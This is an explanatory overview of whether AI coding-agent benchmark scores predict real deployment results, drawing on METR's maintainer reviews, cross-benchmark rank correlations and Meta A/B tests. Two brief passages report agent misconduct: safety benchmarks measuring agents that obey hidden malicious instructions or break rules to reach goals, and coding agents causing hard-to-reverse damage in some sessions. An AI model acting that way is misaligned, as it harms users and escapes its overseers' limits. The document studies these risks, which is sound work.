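Anyone can run RealClawBench's 281 tasks, but without the original sessions, outsiders can't check the rewriting or tell whether the sessions Lv and colleagues removed were harder than those they kept. Meta can't release even the tasks from Harvest, because they contain the company's own code, so Jha and colleagues share only their method and materials such as the prompts for their classifiers.

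Keeping the logs private protects the personal information and business secrets in them. Keeping the code private also makes it less likely that outside models have trained on the answers, which is a risk with public sessions.

Public data allows other researchers to find mistakes. Wu and colleagues released SWE-Together's sessions and simulator prompts, so Kim and colleagues could show that its simulated user was too passive. Nobody outside Meta can examine Harvest in the same way. A company that can't release its logs could still let an independent reviewer compare a random sample of the sessions it removed with the tasks it kept.

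## Does a benchmark score predict results in deployment?

Benchmark scores tend to overstate how often agents succeed in deployment. They more reliably predict which of two agents will do better, provided the agents differ a lot. There is little evidence on how well they track improvement over time.

People use benchmark scores to make separate claims about level (how often an agent will succeed in deployment), ranking (which agent will succeed more often) and trend (how fast agents are improving). If a benchmark leaves something out, one of these claims can be wrong while the others are still right. Suppose two agents score 70% and 60% on a benchmark that ignores code quality, and 30% of each agent's attempts pass but are unusable because the code is poor. Their true success rates are 40% and 30%, so the level is wrong but the ranking is right. The trend is right too if next year's agents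 score 10 points higher and the share of attempts that pass but are unusable is still 30%. But if the higher-scoring agent writes much messier code, the ranking can reverse.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

The clearest evidence on how closely benchmark scores match success rates in deployment comes from code review. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described attempts by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to resolve 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent with the tests from the developers' fixes, as SWE-bench does. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand to judge whether a maintainer could merge them without substantial extra work.

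The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches was ready to merge. The table shows how common each kind of defect was.

| Defect | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
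| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these defects. The patches that passed the tests could still save time. METR estimated that fixing one would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole job. Four passing patches is also a very small sample. If half of all such patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time.

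METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026; "PR" stands for pull request), used a larger sample and real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, and asked them to ignore missing tests because the agents' instructions hadn't called for proper ones.

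As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the SWE-bench score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers rejected some patches only for style, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

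METR also tried counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% ready. The gap was about the same, so the maintainers' high standards for the last details don't explain it.

METR may have overstated the gap by assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 issues, maintainers found a valid patch among the failures for only one issue. But OpenAI found seriously flawed tests or descriptions in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, so maintainers might have accepted more of the failed patches than METR assumed.

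The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The study measures how often an agent's unassisted first attempt is good enough, which matters most to users who want to hand over a job without checking the result. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the agents of late 2026.

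A maintainer's approval is a stricter standard than a benchmark's tests, but it too can overstate how well code works. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. By the study's criterion, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

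### Do benchmarks rank the same models alike?

A ranking of agents can be correct even when their scores contain large errors, if the errors affect all agents about equally. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined this on eight agent benchmarks by predicting full results from a selection of tasks. Rankings remained predictable in conditions where scores did not. The best method of selecting tasks put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

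A ranking is less likely to carry over to a benchmark with a different task source. Four models have scores on both SWE-Together, which comes from recorded coding sessions, and Harbor-Index, which Shi and colleagues curated from many existing benchmarks. The table ranks the models by their published scores on each benchmark. The last two columns give the difference between each model's two ranks (d) and the square of that difference (d²).

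| Model | SWE-Together, June 2026 | Rank | Harbor-Index, September 2026 | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1 | 20.7% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 2 | 28.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 3 | 8.5% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 4 | 4.9% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For n models without ties,

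ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

Four models are too few for this agreement to establish much. They can be ranked in 24 orders, four of which give a correlation of at least 0.8, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well one time in six. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can do interpretability research, also reports a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and a general index of model ability, based on just four models.

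Small score gaps make the result even less certain. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are about five tasks apart on SWE-Together and six apart on Harbor-Index. If their order were reversed on either benchmark, the correlation would be 1.

The harness is another possible source of disagreement. The Harbor-Index scores in the table were measured with Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the other three models. Shi and colleagues also ran every model in a common harness, Terminus-2. GPT-5.5's score dropped from 28.0% to 19.5%, but the four models in the table stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.95 across all nine models tested. In this case the harness changed the scores much more than the ranking, but that isn't always so. In AlphaEval, the best harness for one model was not the best for another.

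Larger comparisons find substantial agreement between benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, a single factor explained most of the variation in scores. They could also choose 12 benchmarks so that each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. However, the models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any reasonable test would put those two in the same order. Someone choosing an agent is usually comparing models much closer in ability.

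A model's rank can also change a lot from one benchmark to another. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kimi K2 falls from fourth on SWE-bench Verified to eighth on Terminal-Bench, and Gemma 4 26B rises from ninth to sixth. Even if the other eight models stayed in the same order, the rank correlation could be no higher than 0.83.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well a ranking would hold up if someone repeated the evaluation with different tasks and harnesses. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, it is

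R = V / [V + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)]

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T reflects how much models' relative performance changes from task to task, H reflects how much it changes from harness to harness, and E is the remaining noise. The evaluation uses t tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × h) toward zero but does nothing about H/h.

Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of rankings of models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across nine benchmarks. The lowest value was for Online-Mind2Web, where even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, had a reliability of at least 0.93 on every benchmark. A company that will deploy the same system the benchmark tested can therefore trust the ranking more than one that plans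 to use the model in its own harness. But reliability here measures only whether the ranking would hold on similar tasks, so a benchmark with highly reliable rankings could still test different work from what the system will do in deployment.

They also compared the models' average scores across these benchmarks with their scores on four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For τ²-bench, τ was 0.33, because the rankings matched on 10 of 15 pairs and differed on five. Adjusting the averages for the effects of harnesses and individual benchmarks raised τ to 0.87, with 14 of 15 pairs matching, but the uncertainty is large because only six models were shared. SWE-bench Verified provides better evidence, with 20 shared models, and the adjustment raised its τ from 0.57 to 0.77.

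Agreement also depends on what the benchmarks test. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual understanding that agents need. Its spatial planning questions rank 12 models in much the same order as an interactive test of similar skills (ρ = 0.90), but the benchmark's correlations with three general tests are only 0.44 to 0.67.

Safety benchmarks may not agree at all on which models are safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10, no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on another. The four benchmarks test different risks, such as obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document or breaking rules to reach a goal, so a model's rank on one does little to predict its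 rank on the others.

### Checking scores against live results

Two benchmarks can agree and still mislead users if both leave out the same thing, such as code quality. METR used the tests and the maintainers' reviews to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
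|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second to a tie for last. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.46. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, and five models are very few, so this is only a sign that tests can misrank models with different weaknesses.

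A more direct check is an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a new version of a product and compares their behavior with that of everyone else. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, used A/B tests at Meta to check whether versions of a tool-using AI assistant that scored higher offline also raised engagement. In the offline test, each version answers 4,832 fixed prompts from past conversations, and a classifier then estimates how likely the user would be to come back within six hours.

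The main comparison covers 113 pairs of versions from eight A/B tests. User engagement changed significantly in 68 of these pairs. The classifier's score predicted a change in 72 pairs, but it was right about only 24 and had the direction backwards in 31. Li and colleagues summarize this with the F1 score, which penalizes both wrong predictions and missed changes:

F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual) = 2 × 24 / (72 + 68) = 34%

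They then used earlier A/B tests to fit a formula that combines the classifier's score with three other inputs, including whether the new version's model is in a higher or lower capability tier than the old version's. The formula got 58 of its 75 predictions right and never got the direction backwards, for an F1 of 81%.

Almost all the improvement came from comparisons between models in different tiers. Within a tier, F1 rose only from 63% to 67%, which could be chance. So an offline score can predict live results, but Meta needed a set of past A/B tests to learn how to interpret it. The predicted outcome was also engagement, which isn't the same as success at a task. People may come back because the assistant helped them or because its first answer didn't work.

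A/B tests can miss problems too. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how developers compared 14 candidate models in four rounds of A/B tests. In the second round, they found that matching the existing product on benchmarks and getting a clean result in the live test were not enough to show that a model was ready for release. They added a benchmark based on qualitative testing to filter out poor candidates earlier.

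### Measuring improvement over time

A benchmark that omits something can still measure the trend correctly if the omission's effect stays the same from year to year. METR's comparison provides what it considers weak evidence that progress on SWE-bench exaggerates progress in useful code. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance appeared to rise faster than the score. The gap between the level of the score and the level of acceptance appears in all three projects.

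Evidence from real work suggests that at least the direction of the trend is right. METR also runs randomized trials that measure how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source developers. Models from early 2025 slowed them down. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), newer models seem to speed developers up, but the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to help with them, so the true speedup is probably larger than the measured one. Others now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

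A benchmark can understate how quickly agents are improving because of the harness it uses. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's time-horizon tests miss it because they don't use those harnesses. Contamination can make improvement look faster than it is. Without knowing the size of each effect, nobody can convert a yearly gain on a benchmark into a yearly gain for users.

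### What companies measure instead

Many companies with deployed agents don't rely on benchmarks. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They focused on the 86 survey responses about deployed systems. The study ran from April to November 2025.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which the study defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They used A/B tests and user feedback, and monitored the live product. The other five teams built their own sets, one from scratch with experts and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In the survey, 74% of those who described their evaluation methods had people check the agent's work, and 52% used a model as a judge.

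Often no suitable benchmark existed, so the teams hadn't necessarily tried benchmarks and found that the scores failed to predict anything. Regulated industries have little public data, and one team customized its agent so heavily for each client that no standard test would fit. One of the teams that did build a benchmark spent months collecting and labeling the data. Pan and colleagues also found many participants through their own professional networks, so the 75% may not hold for companies in general. The study shows how these teams evaluate agents but doesn't test whether their methods work better than a benchmark would.

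Live measures also have serious disadvantages. At Meta, a result takes seven days, and a typical experiment can settle only a handful of the comparisons teams want to make. Some results take much longer. One team in Pan and colleagues' study builds agents for insurance work and learns of mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

Other researchers usually can't reproduce the result of a live test, because they don't have the same users or product, and both keep changing. A benchmark lets them run a new agent on the same tasks months later. This is why Li and colleagues use their offline score to choose which versions to test live, then use the A/B test to decide whether to launch.

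Live tests also expose people to an agent's mistakes. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, hard-to-reverse damage occurred about once in 1,870 sessions. If a new agent doubled that rate, an A/B test would need about 44,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. By then the new agent would have caused about 47 such incidents, and the old one about 24.
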